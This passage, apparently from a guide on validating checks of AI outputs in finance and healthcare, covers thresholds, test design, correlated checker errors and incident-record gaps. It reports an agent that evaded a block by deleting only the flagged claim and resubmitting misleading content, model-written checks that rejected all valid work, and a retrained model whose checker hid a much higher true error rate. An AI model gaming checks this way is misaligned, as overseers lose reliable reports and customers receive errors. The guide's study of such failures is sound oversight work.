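The bank gains $228,600 a month, although the 400 errors the check misses still cost it $200,000. A flag is worth reviewing if it has more than a 4% chance of being a real error ($20 per review ÷ $500 per missed error).

The bank can compare this threshold with a higher and a lower one:

| Threshold | Errors caught | Good outputs flagged | Review cost | Loss avoided | Net gain |
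|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 400 | 990 | $27,800 | $200,000 | $172,200 |
| Medium | 600 | 2,970 | $71,400 | $300,000 | $228,600 |
| Low | 800 | 9,900 | $214,000 | $400,000 | $186,000 |

Moving from the medium to the low threshold costs more than it saves. It adds 7,130 flags, of which only 200 (2.8%) are real errors. Reviewing them costs $142,600 and avoids $100,000 in losses. The overall rate doesn't show this, because 7.5% of all flags at the low threshold are real errors, which is still above the 4% break-even rate.

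These results depend heavily on how common errors are. If the bank improves its model until only 0.1% of outputs are wrong, the medium threshold produces 3,057 flags, of which 60 are real errors. The bank then spends $61,140 to avoid $30,000 in losses. At these costs, the check loses money when the error rate is below about 0.2%.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every error they see. If they recognise only 70%, the loss avoided falls to $210,000 and the net gain to $138,600. The bank also needs enough reviewers. At 20 minutes a flag, 3,570 flags take 1,190 hours, which is a month's work for more than seven people. If the bank has only four reviewers, it should raise the threshold, because a growing backlog will delay good outputs as well as bad ones.

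An average loss of $500 makes sense only if the errors are fairly similar. A hospital shouldn't average the harm from a misspelt name with the harm from a fatal dose. It can instead set a separate threshold for each level of potential harm, and send the most dangerous kinds of output to a person whatever their score.

### When a check fires

Blocking an output can leave the work undone. In a separate experiment with 50 simulated buyers, Shi and colleagues compared blocking a bad proposal with replacing it with an acceptable one and checking again. Neither method let a violation through, but 60% of negotiations ended in a valid deal with blocking alone, compared with 94% with replacement. The replacement was often simple, such as raising a price that was below the seller's minimum to that minimum. A hospital can't correct a suspicious dose so easily, because the software can't determine which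 dose the doctor meant.

Another option is to return the output to the AI system with the reason for the block. Eminovic and colleagues allowed two revisions for each blocked action. This often worked, but a serious error remained in 24% of the runs in which a check correctly blocked an action. In some of these, the agent removed only the claim that triggered the block and resubmitted the misleading content. The check should therefore examine the whole revised output, and a person should take over after one or two failed attempts. In another run, the safeguards blocked an acceptable summary four times, and the agent never saved it.

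If a person has to take over, the organisation must name that person and set a time limit. A flagged loan summary can wait until the next morning, but a morphine order at 2 a.m. needs an on-duty pharmacist or doctor. The hospital also has to decide what to do if the check stops working. It might let routine notes through and review them later, but hold every opioid order until someone checks the dose by hand.

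## Testing the checks and keeping them current

The insurer built its checks from last year's failures, so testing them on those same failures is a poor guide to how well they will catch next year's. Building the checks on half of the records and testing them on the other half helps, but a random split can still overstate a check's catch rate when failures come in clusters. Suppose 40 of the insurer's 100 confirmed failures came from one September storm that produced hundreds of similar claims. A random split puts about 20 storm cases in each half. A check built on the first half can recognise storm cases, so it catches all 20 in the second half, along with 15 of the other 30 failures. Its catch rate in the test is 70%, but in a year without such a storm it would be about 50%.

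### Holding back the latest records

Splitting the records by date gives a fairer test because, in practice, the check will have to handle cases that arrive after it is built. The insurer builds the check from records up to the end of September and tests it on those from October to December. The Federal Reserve's 2026 guidance lists such "out-of-time" testing among the ordinary ways to test a bank's models.

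The newest records are also the least complete, because many customers who were refused in December won't have appealed by January. If a refusal was wrong but nobody has appealed it yet, the test counts a false alarm when the check flags it and doesn't count a miss when the check passes it. The insurer should wait until most outcomes are in before running the test, but still build the check only from what it knew at the end of September.

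One quarter may also be unusually quiet, so the insurer can repeat the test by building the check on records from January to June, testing it on July to September, then moving both periods forward. Each test period can provide only one fair test, because anyone who adjusts the check after seeing the result has used those records to build it.

### Holding back a family of failures

To test how well a check catches an unfamiliar kind of error, the insurer removes every failure of one kind, builds the check from the rest and tests it on the failures it removed. A date split doesn't test this, since most of October's errors resemble September's. For letters that misstate the documents, the kinds might be wrong dates, wrong amounts, wrong names and wrong policy wording. If the check is a model that judges letters, the insurer would give it examples of three kinds and test it on the fourth, repeating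 this until each kind had been left out once.

A check can lose much of its accuracy on new kinds of data. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) trained a detector to find false statements that two language models had both accepted as true. Its AUC was 0.82 on the kinds of material it was trained on, but fell to 0.64–0.66 on datasets it had never seen, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

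This test suits checks that are supposed to generalise. A rule that requires a plumber's report is not meant to catch wrong dates, so missing them is not a fault. The result can also be too optimistic, because even the family held back is one that somebody has already discovered. Narrow families make this worse: if "wrong year" and "wrong month" count as separate families, a check built using one will probably catch the other.

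### Planting errors in live work

Tests on old records don't show how people respond to a flag. Planted errors, which are wrong outputs deliberately inserted into live work to see whether they get through, test both the check and the people who respond to it. Suppose a bank plants 50 loan summaries that report the wrong year's profit, and a coordinator with a list of them steps in before any officer approves a loan based on one. The check flags 45, and reviewers correct 36 of those. The check caught 90% of the errors (with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 79% to 96%), but only 72% were corrected. A hospital should use a fictitious patient, because a coordinator might step in too late to prevent harm to a real one.

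Planted errors are often easier to catch than real ones. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026), a mathematical paper on chains of checkers, argues that a checker can catch random errors very well and still miss the ones its own system tends to make, so a fair test has to use the system's own errors. The bank could plant altered copies of past mistakes. But most mistakes on file are there because someone caught them, so the best ones to copy are those that were accepted at first and found later in random reviews. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the planted errors. There seems to be no published field study of this method for AI checks in banking, insurance or healthcare.

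Planting good outputs is also worthwhile, especially if software wrote the check. In *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 19 AI models wrote checks for 222 tasks. Depending on the model, the checks rejected an average of 79% to 96% of the bad solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of the good ones. In the records analysed in detail, about nine in ten wrongful rejections came from checks that rejected everything. For one banking task, GPT-6 Astra wrote a list of permitted tools that omitted a harmless look-up, so its check rejected all nine valid solutions. The model's own tests omitted the same look-up, and it never confirmed that any complete, valid solution would pass.

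Yin and colleagues also describe two low-effort ways to test the tests. The first is to run a dummy check that passes everything and another that blocks everything. If either does well, the test cases are too one-sided. The second, mutation testing, is to disable one condition in the real check and run the tests again. If no result changes, the tests don't cover that condition. Yin and colleagues excluded 45 of 267 tasks because their screening found faults in the original, human-made checks. In 35 of those tasks, the fault was that the software counted skipped tests as passes.

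### Running a check silently

Before letting a new check block outputs, a firm can run it silently on live outputs for a few weeks, recording its verdicts without acting on them. This measures how many flags the check will raise on current work, since estimates based on old records may be far off. If a bank expected 3,570 flags a month and the silent check records 6,000, the bank finds out before its reviewers have more flags than they can handle.

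A silent trial shows the bank how often the check fires, but someone still has to judge a random sample of outputs, flagged and unflagged, to find out how often it is right. That review must be blind, as with overrides. A month-long trial can also miss the year-end rush, and it can't show how staff will behave once flags interrupt them. The firm must decide beforehand what to do if the silent check detects something dangerous, because a hospital can't let a tenfold overdose go ahead to avoid disturbing the trial.

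One bank's work on money-laundering alerts comes close to this method. According to Banking Today's *GRC Corner* (2025), the bank trained a model on a year of alerts and the results of their review, tested it for six months and adjusted it after feedback from users. After that, the model began scoring alerts so that staff could examine the riskiest first. Banking Today doesn't report how many errors the bank found during the test, or whether staff could see the scores during that time.

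A check can also differ from its design because of a mistyped limit or a missing data field. Hong Kong's banking supervisor, the HKMA, tested for this by rebuilding banks' alert rules from their written specifications and comparing the resulting alerts with those from the live systems. *Insights for Design, Implementation and Optimisation of Transaction Monitoring Systems* (2024) reports that most of the rules worked as intended.

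### Sampling just below the threshold

Banks have a more established way to find what a working check misses. Their anti-money-laundering systems raise an alert when a transaction or pattern crosses a threshold, and investigators decide whether to file a suspicious activity report with the authorities. Nobody normally looks at anything below the threshold. In *below-threshold testing*, also called below-the-line testing, investigators examine a sample of what just escaped:

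1. Choose one or more narrow bands immediately below the threshold.
2. Draw cases at random from each band.
3. Mix them with ordinary alerts so that investigators can't tell which are which.
4. Have the investigators decide each case as usual.
5. Multiply the share that deserved a report by the number of cases in the band.

Suppose a bank's threshold is $50,000 moved through an account in a week, and it tests a month of data:

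| Weekly total | Accounts in band | Sampled | Deserved a report | Estimated reports missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $45,000 to $50,000 | 400 | 100 | 8 | 32 |
| $40,000 to $45,000 | 500 | 100 | 1 | 5 |

Lowering the threshold to $45,000 would add 400 alerts a month and about 32 reports, or one report for every 12 or 13 alerts. Lowering it further to $40,000 would add another 500 alerts and only about five more reports. The first change looks worthwhile, although the 95% confidence interval for the 32 additional reports is about 16 to 60.

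The method finds only cases that fall within the two bands, so it will miss someone who spreads $200,000 across forty accounts. A report also records a suspicion rather than a proven crime, so the test measures how well the checks agree with investigators.

HKMA found that banks in its review commonly set thresholds using statistical methods, including testing above and below the threshold. One bank did something similar with an AI model that scored each alert and automatically discounted the low-risk ones. Staff checked a sample of the discounted alerts, and the bank tracked the percentage that the model had discounted wrongly. An insurer could do the same with claims that score just under its fraud threshold.

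In the best-documented case, a bank tested its alert thresholds and ignored the results. U.S. Bank used ordinary monitoring software and capped the number of alerts from its six most productive rules, largely to suit the number of investigators it employed. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), from the US Treasury bureau that polices financial crime, describes how the bank began sampling transactions just below the alert thresholds in 2007. In November 2011 its staff concluded that an average of 50% of the transactions sampled over the previous year had led to a suspicious activity report. Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds, but the bank stopped the testing in April 2012.

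*Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, describes rates of suspicious activity between 25% and 80% in samples taken just below the bank's alert threshold. The parent company agreed to pay $528 million. When the bank later re-examined six months of activity, it generated 24,179 extra alerts and filed 2,121 reports, or about one for every 11 alerts. This is far lower than the 50% in the samples, perhaps because suspicious cases become rarer further from the threshold. A rate measured just below the threshold shouldn't be applied to everything beneath it.

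### How a check goes out of date

A check that passes all these tests can still become less reliable, often because the AI model has been replaced. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) tested one fixed checker, GPT-4o mini, on answers to school maths problems from models of increasing size. The checker accepted 12% of the wrong answers from the smallest model and 55% of those from a model 28 times larger, whose mistakes were subtler. On harder problems, a stronger checker missed only about 5% of the errors, but it rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong.

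A drop in flags after a model change can look like progress even when more errors are reaching customers. Suppose an insurer's old model makes 100 errors in 1,000 outputs and its check misses 12. The new model makes 40 errors in the same number of outputs, but the check misses 22 of them (55%). Correct flags fall from 88 to 18, while errors that reach customers rise from 12 to 22. Prove AI, a software vendor, makes the same point about falling flag rates in general and recommends that an experienced person review a sample of the items the system cleared.

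People also adapt. Adjusters may discover that entering "no plumber available" removes a flag, and customers may learn to keep payments under a limit. Both behaviors leave patterns in the records. If a bank introduces a $10,000 limit and payments between $9,500 and $10,000 rise from 90 a month to 300, some customers have probably worked out the limit.

A policy change can make a correct stored answer wrong. If the insurer starts covering gradual leaks, every regression case that expects a refusal under exclusion 4(c) will fail a system that answers correctly. Each case should therefore record the policy version it depends on, so that someone can find and correct the affected cases before the new policy takes effect. CBUAE's *Automated Transaction Monitoring*, guidance from the central bank of the United Arab Emirates, advises firms to aim for a review at least once a year to account for changes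 in law, internal procedures and best practice. The banks in HKMA's review did this every 12 to 24 months, and some also did so after events such as a surge in alerts or a new product.

Passing the regression cases can become the goal. A developer under pressure can add a line to the prompt for each failed case until all of them pass, without making the system any better at handling unfamiliar claims. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of global banks, sees a similar problem in money-laundering controls. It believes that insisting that no past suspicious report be "left behind" produces ineffective programmes with too many alerts. A firm can reduce the temptation by hiding some cases from developers and replacing a portion every quarter with recent failures.

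The risk is greater if the firm trains the AI on its check's verdicts. Rajput and colleagues tried to improve a small model by repeatedly retraining it on corrected versions of the answers that the checker had rejected, but the model got worse. According to the checker, the error rate of the answers delivered to users stayed near 3%, while the true rate moved between 14% and 32%. The experiment used one small model and a single training run, so a repeat might produce different error rates. Even so, no firm should estimate its error rate using only the check that decides what goes out.

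### When the checker makes the same mistakes

A model is especially likely to miss errors when it checks its own work. In *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), six fairly small models answered questions about medical images and then judged the answers. On average, the models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers. Each model was also more likely to accept its own errors than other models' errors, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53. At those ratios, a model that accepts half of other models' wrong answers would accept between 70% and 90% of its own. Hiding the original answer and asking the model to start again didn't help much, because it made the same or a compatible error 79% of the time.

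Different models also make some of the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Errors overlapped more between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even those from different companies.

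A panel of judges is therefore worth less than its size suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

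When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time. The questions were often ambiguous, so shared errors may be less common on claims with clear answers.

Changing the type of model may not help either. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared language models with two "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers rather than text. On the decision models' most confident errors, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time for one decision model and 86.5% for the other. Unrelated errors would have matched about half the time. Passing a decision model's uncertain cases to a language model improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge.

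An AI and its checker can make the same mistake when they share data, even if they are different models, because a fact missing from the file is missing for both. In its guidance, the Federal Reserve tells banks to consider the combined risk of models that rely on common data, assumptions or methods.

### How much a different checker helps

The usual response is to choose a checker from another model family, and there is good evidence that this works better than self-checking. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of problems. Checking improved results most when the checker came from a different family and least when a model checked itself. The benefit shrank as the two models' answers became more alike.

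Gorbett and colleagues found a much smaller benefit when they counted the false statements that both of two models accepted. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the models' judgements, it rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Their formula explains why. If *p* and *q* are the shares of false statements that each model accepts, and *r* is the correlation between their errors, then:

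both accept = *pq* + *r* × √(*p*(1 − *p*) × *q*(1 − *q*))

Suppose each model accepts 20% of false statements. If the correlation between their errors is 0.36, both accept the same 9.8% of false statements. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but choosing a second model that accepts only 10% lowers it to 6.3%. A bank choosing a checker should therefore look at its accuracy on the bank's own errors before considering who made it.

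Giving the checker a narrower question or new evidence can help even if the model stays the same. *VeriHarness* (2026) attributes the benefit of same-model checking partly to looking up sources and repeating calculations for one specific claim, though errors can still be missed if nobody examines the claim or the evidence is inconclusive. Jin and colleagues similarly asked the model to report one visible detail that would distinguish two possible answers, without showing it either answer. This caught 23.9% of the errors the model had previously accepted, but also rejected 12.1% of the correct answers it had accepted. An insurer could likewise ask a model only for the date of the burst on the plumber's report, and have code compare that date with the letter.

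Human reviewers seem to overlap less. Kohli estimates that panels of people provided between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on the same tasks, roughly twice as many as the AI panel. The estimate is approximate because it uses ten sampled human answers per question and treats the people as interchangeable. These people also answered without seeing an AI's opinion, and a reviewer who reads the AI's recommendation first may lose much of that independence.

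### When to revise, retire or replace a check

A firm should review a check whenever the model, prompt, policy or product changes, and at least once a year even if nothing seems to have changed. If the check has the information it needs but uses it badly, the firm can revise it. If it lacks that information, changing the threshold won't help, and the firm needs a different check. The firm should retire a check that costs more than it saves even at the best threshold, or when the error it was built to catch can no longer occur.

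| Sign | Response |
|---|---|
| Flags rise or fall sharply after a model update. | Revise. Review samples of flagged and passed outputs, then reset the threshold. |
| Sampling finds many real errors just below the threshold. | Revise. Lower the threshold if there are enough reviewers. |
| A policy change makes stored answers wrong. | Revise the rule and the regression cases before the policy takes effect. |
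| Cases bunch just under a limit, or staff enter the same phrase to clear a flag. | Replace the limit or field with one that people can't easily adjust. |
| The check misses errors because it reads the same incomplete file as the AI. | Replace it with one that uses another source. |
| The check reverses more right outputs than wrong ones. | Retire it, unless a different threshold fixes the problem. |
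| Another check catches everything this one does. | Retire the more expensive of the two. |

A check can do net harm without anyone noticing, because its successes are easier to remember than its mistakes. In *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added a checker to a system that chose among plans for disaster response. The checker corrected 90 wrong choices but overturned 175 right ones, so a firm that recorded only the corrections would have considered it a success.

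If a check hasn't fired for a year, the AI may have stopped making the error, or the check may have stopped working, for example because someone renamed a data field. The firm can find out whether the check still works by planting an error. If it does, and it guards against something like a fatal dose, it is probably worth keeping, since it takes up no reviewer time unless it fires. If the firm retires a check, it can leave it running silently for a few months to see whether the error comes back.

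## What the records can and cannot show about safety

A check that passes its tests shows that a firm can catch certain errors. Directors, regulators and customers usually ask broader questions, such as whether the system is safe or improving, and the easiest answer is a number from the failure records. On its own, a count such as "12 incidents this year" shows only that incidents happen, even if the number sounds reassuringly low.

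### Four claims

A firm might use its records to support any of these claims:

| Claim | What the firm needs |
|---|---|
| This failure can happen. | One case that someone has verified |
| This failure is common. | The exposure, and the share of failures that reach the records |
| Failures are becoming rarer. | Both figures for both periods, and a definition of failure that hasn't changed |
| The system is safe. | All of the above, an agreed limit on harm, and evidence about severe failures too rare to have appeared yet |

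Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain that a raw count mixes three things: how much people use a system, how often it causes harm per use, and how often anyone notices and reports the harm. As a formula:

recorded failures = outputs × failure rate × share recorded

Suppose the invented insurer's system produces 10,000 outputs in January, 2% of them are wrong, and staff record a fifth of the errors. By July it produces 20,000 outputs, 1.5% are wrong, and staff record two-fifths:

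January: 10,000 × 2% × 20% = 40

July: 20,000 × 1.5% × 40% = 120

The count has tripled, although the system makes a quarter fewer errors per output than before.

A change of definition can have the same effect. If a hospital starts to count every dose that its software blocks as a near miss, its total may jump even though nothing has changed on the wards. Hospitals also don't all define harm the same way, and the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Adverse Events* recommends that American health agencies agree on common definitions and a shared classification.

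### How much hospitals leave out

The share of events that get recorded is the hardest of the three figures to find. Hospitals have measured it directly, because patients' charts provide a separate account of what happened. Reviewers read the charts, list the harmful events they find and look for each one in the hospital's reporting system. The studies below cover harm of every kind, whether or not AI was involved.

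*Incident reporting systems*, a comparison of two hospital divisions, cites earlier research in which the reporting system held only 15% of the incidents that a chart review found. *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool* cites a 2016 review in which voluntary reports included about 4% of the adverse events that chart reviewers found by looking for clues such as an abnormal laboratory result.

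The American inspectors who sampled insurers' denials have also studied patient harm in hospitals. Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025) reports that they identified 299 harm events among 770 Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2018. Hospitals answered questions about 266 of these events. They had not captured 49% of the 266 in any reporting or surveillance system, and their answers did not make clear whether they had captured another 16%.

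Even when hospitals capture a patient harm event, they do not always report it outside the hospital. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, hospitals had captured 94 of 266 harm events. Federal or state rules required them to report 15 of the 94 to an outside body, but they reported only five. The outside reports therefore covered about 2% of the 266 events.

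*Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, from the HHS Office of Inspector General, found that in many cases staff did not think of the event as harm, or said that capturing it was not standard practice. Concealment therefore doesn't seem to be the main reason for the gaps in hospitals' records. AI errors could be even easier to leave out, as in the example of the late antibiotics.

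These figures vary too much for a firm to assume that one of them applies to its own records. If 4% of events reach the records, 100 reports represent 2,500 events, but at 51% they represent fewer than 200. A firm can estimate its own share by reviewing a random sample of outputs and counting how many of the errors were already in the records. It can also plant errors and count how many staff report. If they report 12 of 40, the share is about 30%, at least for errors as noticeable as the planted ones.

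### Estimating a total from two channels

A firm that has two separate ways of finding failures can also use the overlap between them. Suppose the insurer's staff report 60 wrongful refusals in a year, customers complain about 50, and 15 appear in both lists. Staff therefore found 15 of the 50 refusals that customers found, or 30%. If they found the same share of all wrongful refusals, their 60 reports are 30% of the total:

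60 × 50 ÷ 15 = 200

The two lists contain 95 different refusals, so about 105 of the estimated 200 are missing from both. This method is called capture–recapture because biologists use it to count animals by tagging, releasing and recatching them. Because so few cases appear in both lists, the 95% confidence interval for the total is wide, from about 145 to 285.

The method assumes that the channels are independent, meaning that a refusal on one list is no more and no less likely to appear on the other. In practice, both adjusters and customers probably pay more attention to large claims. The same 60, 50 and 15 might break down like this:

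| Refused claims | Staff found | Customers found | Both found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 30 | 20 | 12 | 50 |
| Small | 30 | 30 | 3 | 300 |

Adding the two estimates gives 350 wrongful refusals instead of 200. When both channels are more likely to record the same cases, the overlap is too large and the combined estimate is too low. Separating the cases by size or severity helps, provided each group has enough overlap for an estimate.

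Two channels can also tend to catch different cases, which makes the estimate too high. If an adjuster corrects a wrongful refusal before the letter goes out, the customer has nothing to complain about. An overlap of 5 instead of 15 would raise the estimate to 600. *A Comprehensive Overview of Medical Error in Hospitals* reports that diagnosis accounted for 0.8% of incident reports but 16% of the problems that reviewers found in the charts of patients who had died. For treatment and procedures, the figures were 7.7% and 40%. Two such sources would share few cases even if each covered its own area thoroughly.

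Neither channel can reveal a refusal that nobody recognises as wrong, so the estimate leaves those out as well.

Real data on AI medical devices allow a rough test of the method. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) searched for 903 devices in the FDA's adverse-event reports and in safety notices that manufacturers had issued in 18 European countries. They found 52 devices in the FDA reports and 41 in the European notices, with 16 in both. The formula gives about 133 devices with a reportable problem, compared with the 77 that appear in at least one source.

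For devices that manufacturers recalled, the true total is known to be 43. The American reports included 14 of them and the European notices 15, with 8 in both:

14 × 15 ÷ 8 = 26

On this estimate, about five recalled devices should be missing from both sources, but 22 were. Widely used devices probably attract reports everywhere, while a device not sold in Europe can't appear in a European notice. The comparison isn't exact, because a manufacturer may recall a device before anything goes wrong with it, but it suggests that the 133 is a low estimate.

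### A success rate that looks too good

Missing failures also distort percentages. Bauer (2026), in *Insuring the Fallback*, considers professional firms that promise clients a person will step in when an AI system fails on a job. In the model, every successful rescue reaches the record, but only some of the failed ones do. If ρ is the true share of failures that people rescue and φ is the share of failed rescues that someone records, then:

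recorded rescue rate = ρ ÷ (ρ + φ(1 − ρ))

If staff rescue 700 of 1,000 AI failures, the true rescue rate is 70%. But if the record contains all 700 rescued failures and only a quarter of the 300 others (75), the recorded rate is 700 ÷ 775, or 90%. In Bauer's own example, a true rate of 83.8% appears as 89.6%.

Collecting more records of the same kind doesn't help, because ten thousand of them would still give 90%. The firm has to know φ, and then it can reverse the formula. If z is the recorded rate:

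true rescue rate = φz ÷ (1 − (1 − φ)z)

If a quarter of failed rescues reach the record (φ = 0.25), a recorded success rate of 90.3% corresponds to a true rate of 70%. If the firm mistakenly believes that half of them are recorded, the same calculation gives 82%.

The assumption that every success is recorded fits a firm that advertises its rescues. In a hospital, the recorded success rate could be too low, because a nurse who corrects a dose in ten seconds may not write it up, while a serious injury is harder to leave out. If staff recorded only a tenth of the 700 rescues but all 300 failures, the recorded rate would be 70 ÷ 370, or 19%, instead of 70%.

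Bauer adds that the correction is only statistical. The provider's incentives change once clients use the record to decide what to pay, and correcting the figure doesn't make the provider report truthfully.

### When more reports are good news

Reports of harm can rise a lot without any rise in harm. HHS Office of Inspector General's *Adverse Events in Hospitals* puts the share of hospitalised Medicare patients who suffered harm at 27% in October 2008 and a quarter in October 2018. Over roughly the same period, hospitals captured a much larger share of harm events. In 2012 the inspectors found that hospitals captured 14% of them, according to Lean Blog's *Hospitals Still Miss Half of Patient Harm Events* (2026). In the newer study, hospitals captured between 35% and 51%, depending on how the unclear cases are counted.

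For every 1,000 patients, counting one event per harmed patient, that gives:

earlier: 270 × 14% = 38 recorded

later: 250 × 35% = 88 recorded, or as many as 128

Recorded harm would have more than doubled while actual harm fell slightly. This is a rough reconstruction from separate reports, but the share of harm that was recorded changed much more than the amount of harm.

A vendor's own count of misuse can also be higher because the vendor looks harder for it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, combines several sources into an index of AI incidents and warns that figures from OpenAI and Anthropic partly reflect how much those companies invest in detection.

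To find out whether reports rose because errors did or because staff became more willing to report them, a firm needs a measure that doesn't depend on that willingness. The best one is a blind review of a random sample every quarter, under the same instructions each time. The type of report offers a weaker clue. If staff have only become more willing to report, most of the extra reports should describe minor errors and near misses, while reports of severe injuries, which are harder to overlook, should stay about level.

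A fall in reports needs the same scrutiny. The AI may have improved, or staff may be reporting less because a manager tied bonuses to a low incident count or a redesigned form added ten compulsory fields.

Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than totals, because a constant bias cancels out. If a bank always records a fifth of its errors and the recorded rate halves, the true rate has also halved. But a new AI system often arrives with new training, new forms and more attention, all of which affect how much people report.

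### What news-based databases count

The public collections of AI incidents have all these problems at once. The AI Incident Database (AIID) draws mainly on news reports, as does the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. Ezell and colleagues observe that such databases hold mostly high-level information, which is enough to sort incidents into broad types.

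Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between a harm and an entry in an incident database. Someone must be able to detect the harm, recognise that AI was behind it and create a record. The record must then reach a person who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the event must fit the database's definition. If each filter let through half of the failures that reached it, fewer than 2 in 100 would be recorded. A shocking chatbot reply in English is likely to be recorded, but a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English probably won't be, because no single applicant can see the pattern.

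*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 incidents with companies' financial filings and acknowledges that media-based databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. In its data, OpenAI is linked to more incidents than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet. But OpenAI also has an enormous number of users and constant press coverage, so the count doesn't show that its products are unusually dangerous.

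*Underwriting the Agent Economy* predicts that the AI Incident Database will receive more entries when AI is in the news, and fewer as AI becomes routine and individual failures stop making headlines. It suggests that the second effect is probably much stronger, but measures neither.

The counts also depend on how each database groups reports into incidents. In the AIID data used in *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025), editors had sorted 3,805 reports by hand into 815 incidents. The OECD monitor uses language models to classify clusters of articles over a rolling four-day window, so an article about the same event that appears a week later can become a separate incident. When Mengesha and colleagues compared the two databases, the AIID held 1,460 incidents and the OECD monitor held 9,218. Duplicates and general articles about AI risks account for an unknown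 part of the difference.

Public incident databases have a particular gap in finance. Gupta, Papyshev and Kwok (2025) explain in *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* that financial firms report AI trading failures confidentially to regulators. Gupta and colleagues searched several public databases in December 2024 and found that they omitted multiple algorithmic trading incidents that had appeared in the news or on regulators' websites. A bank that finds few entries about banks in the AIID therefore learns very little about how safe AI is in banking.

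#### A count of chatbot incidents

Despite these faults, Mengesha and colleagues tried to find a trend in how often AI chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, self-harm when American users sought support about it. The OECD monitor had 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and articles about general patterns, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

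They then estimated totals from surveys, web traffic and figures that OpenAI had published:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in which users sought such support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful or inadequate response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with such a response | 60% | 33% |

The number of harmful or inadequate responses rose by about two-thirds, while the rate per conversation fell by almost half. Both figures matter because a company could truthfully report the lower rate while more people came to harm.

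The estimate is fragile, however, because the fall in the rate comes entirely from OpenAI's own tests of its models on difficult conversations. Mengesha and colleagues applied the results of those tests to every other chatbot. When they allowed for uncertainty, they calculated a 59% probability that use was growing while harm per use fell, and a 10% probability that both were rising. They could not classify the trend in the remaining 32% of simulations.

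### AI devices in the FDA's reports

Medical devices have a more formal reporting system. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA, which publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) matched 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 with 823 AI devices.

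Two products, a laboratory system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, account for 594 of the reports, or 63%. Babic and colleagues decline to conclude that either product is unsafe, because nobody knows how often people used each device. The manufacturers may just be more diligent about reporting. (Babic and colleagues also write that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports, but in their table the four largest product types account for only 82%.)

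Many reports lack basic facts. None gives the location of the event, 32% have no date, and 73% don't show whether the reporter was a health professional. Dates and reporters' details were missing more often than in reports on medical devices in general. The categories, such as death and injury, are unreliable too. The sample contains two deaths, but nothing in either report suggests that the device was responsible. One injury followed a heart analysis that had wrongly cleared a patient, but the manufacturer traced the mistake to a human analyst.

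Even finding the AI devices is difficult. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* reports that the standard device names have no code for AI, so its researchers had to screen entries by hand.

Two patients who had strokes sued in Texas, alleging that the AI in a surgical navigation system called TruDi contributed to their injuries. In Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, the manufacturer says that the FDA reports "do nothing more than indicate that a TruDi system was in use". The company has an interest in saying so, but it is right about the reports' limits. They aren't designed to determine causes, so they can't clear the device either.

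*From model failure to system harm* (2026), a review of AI safety in healthcare, found no single estimate of AI-related harm based on a known number of uses. It cites an analysis of 266 reports on machine-learning devices, of which 16% described harm and 4% described near misses. In most workplaces near misses should greatly outnumber injuries, so the low near-miss figure probably reflects what manufacturers have to report.

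### No errors in 3,000 outputs

A firm that wants to call its system safe will often point to an absence of harm. How much this proves depends on how many outputs somebody checked. Suppose assessors fully check 3,000 randomly chosen outputs and find no harmful error. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of such a clean result would be:

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ = 5%

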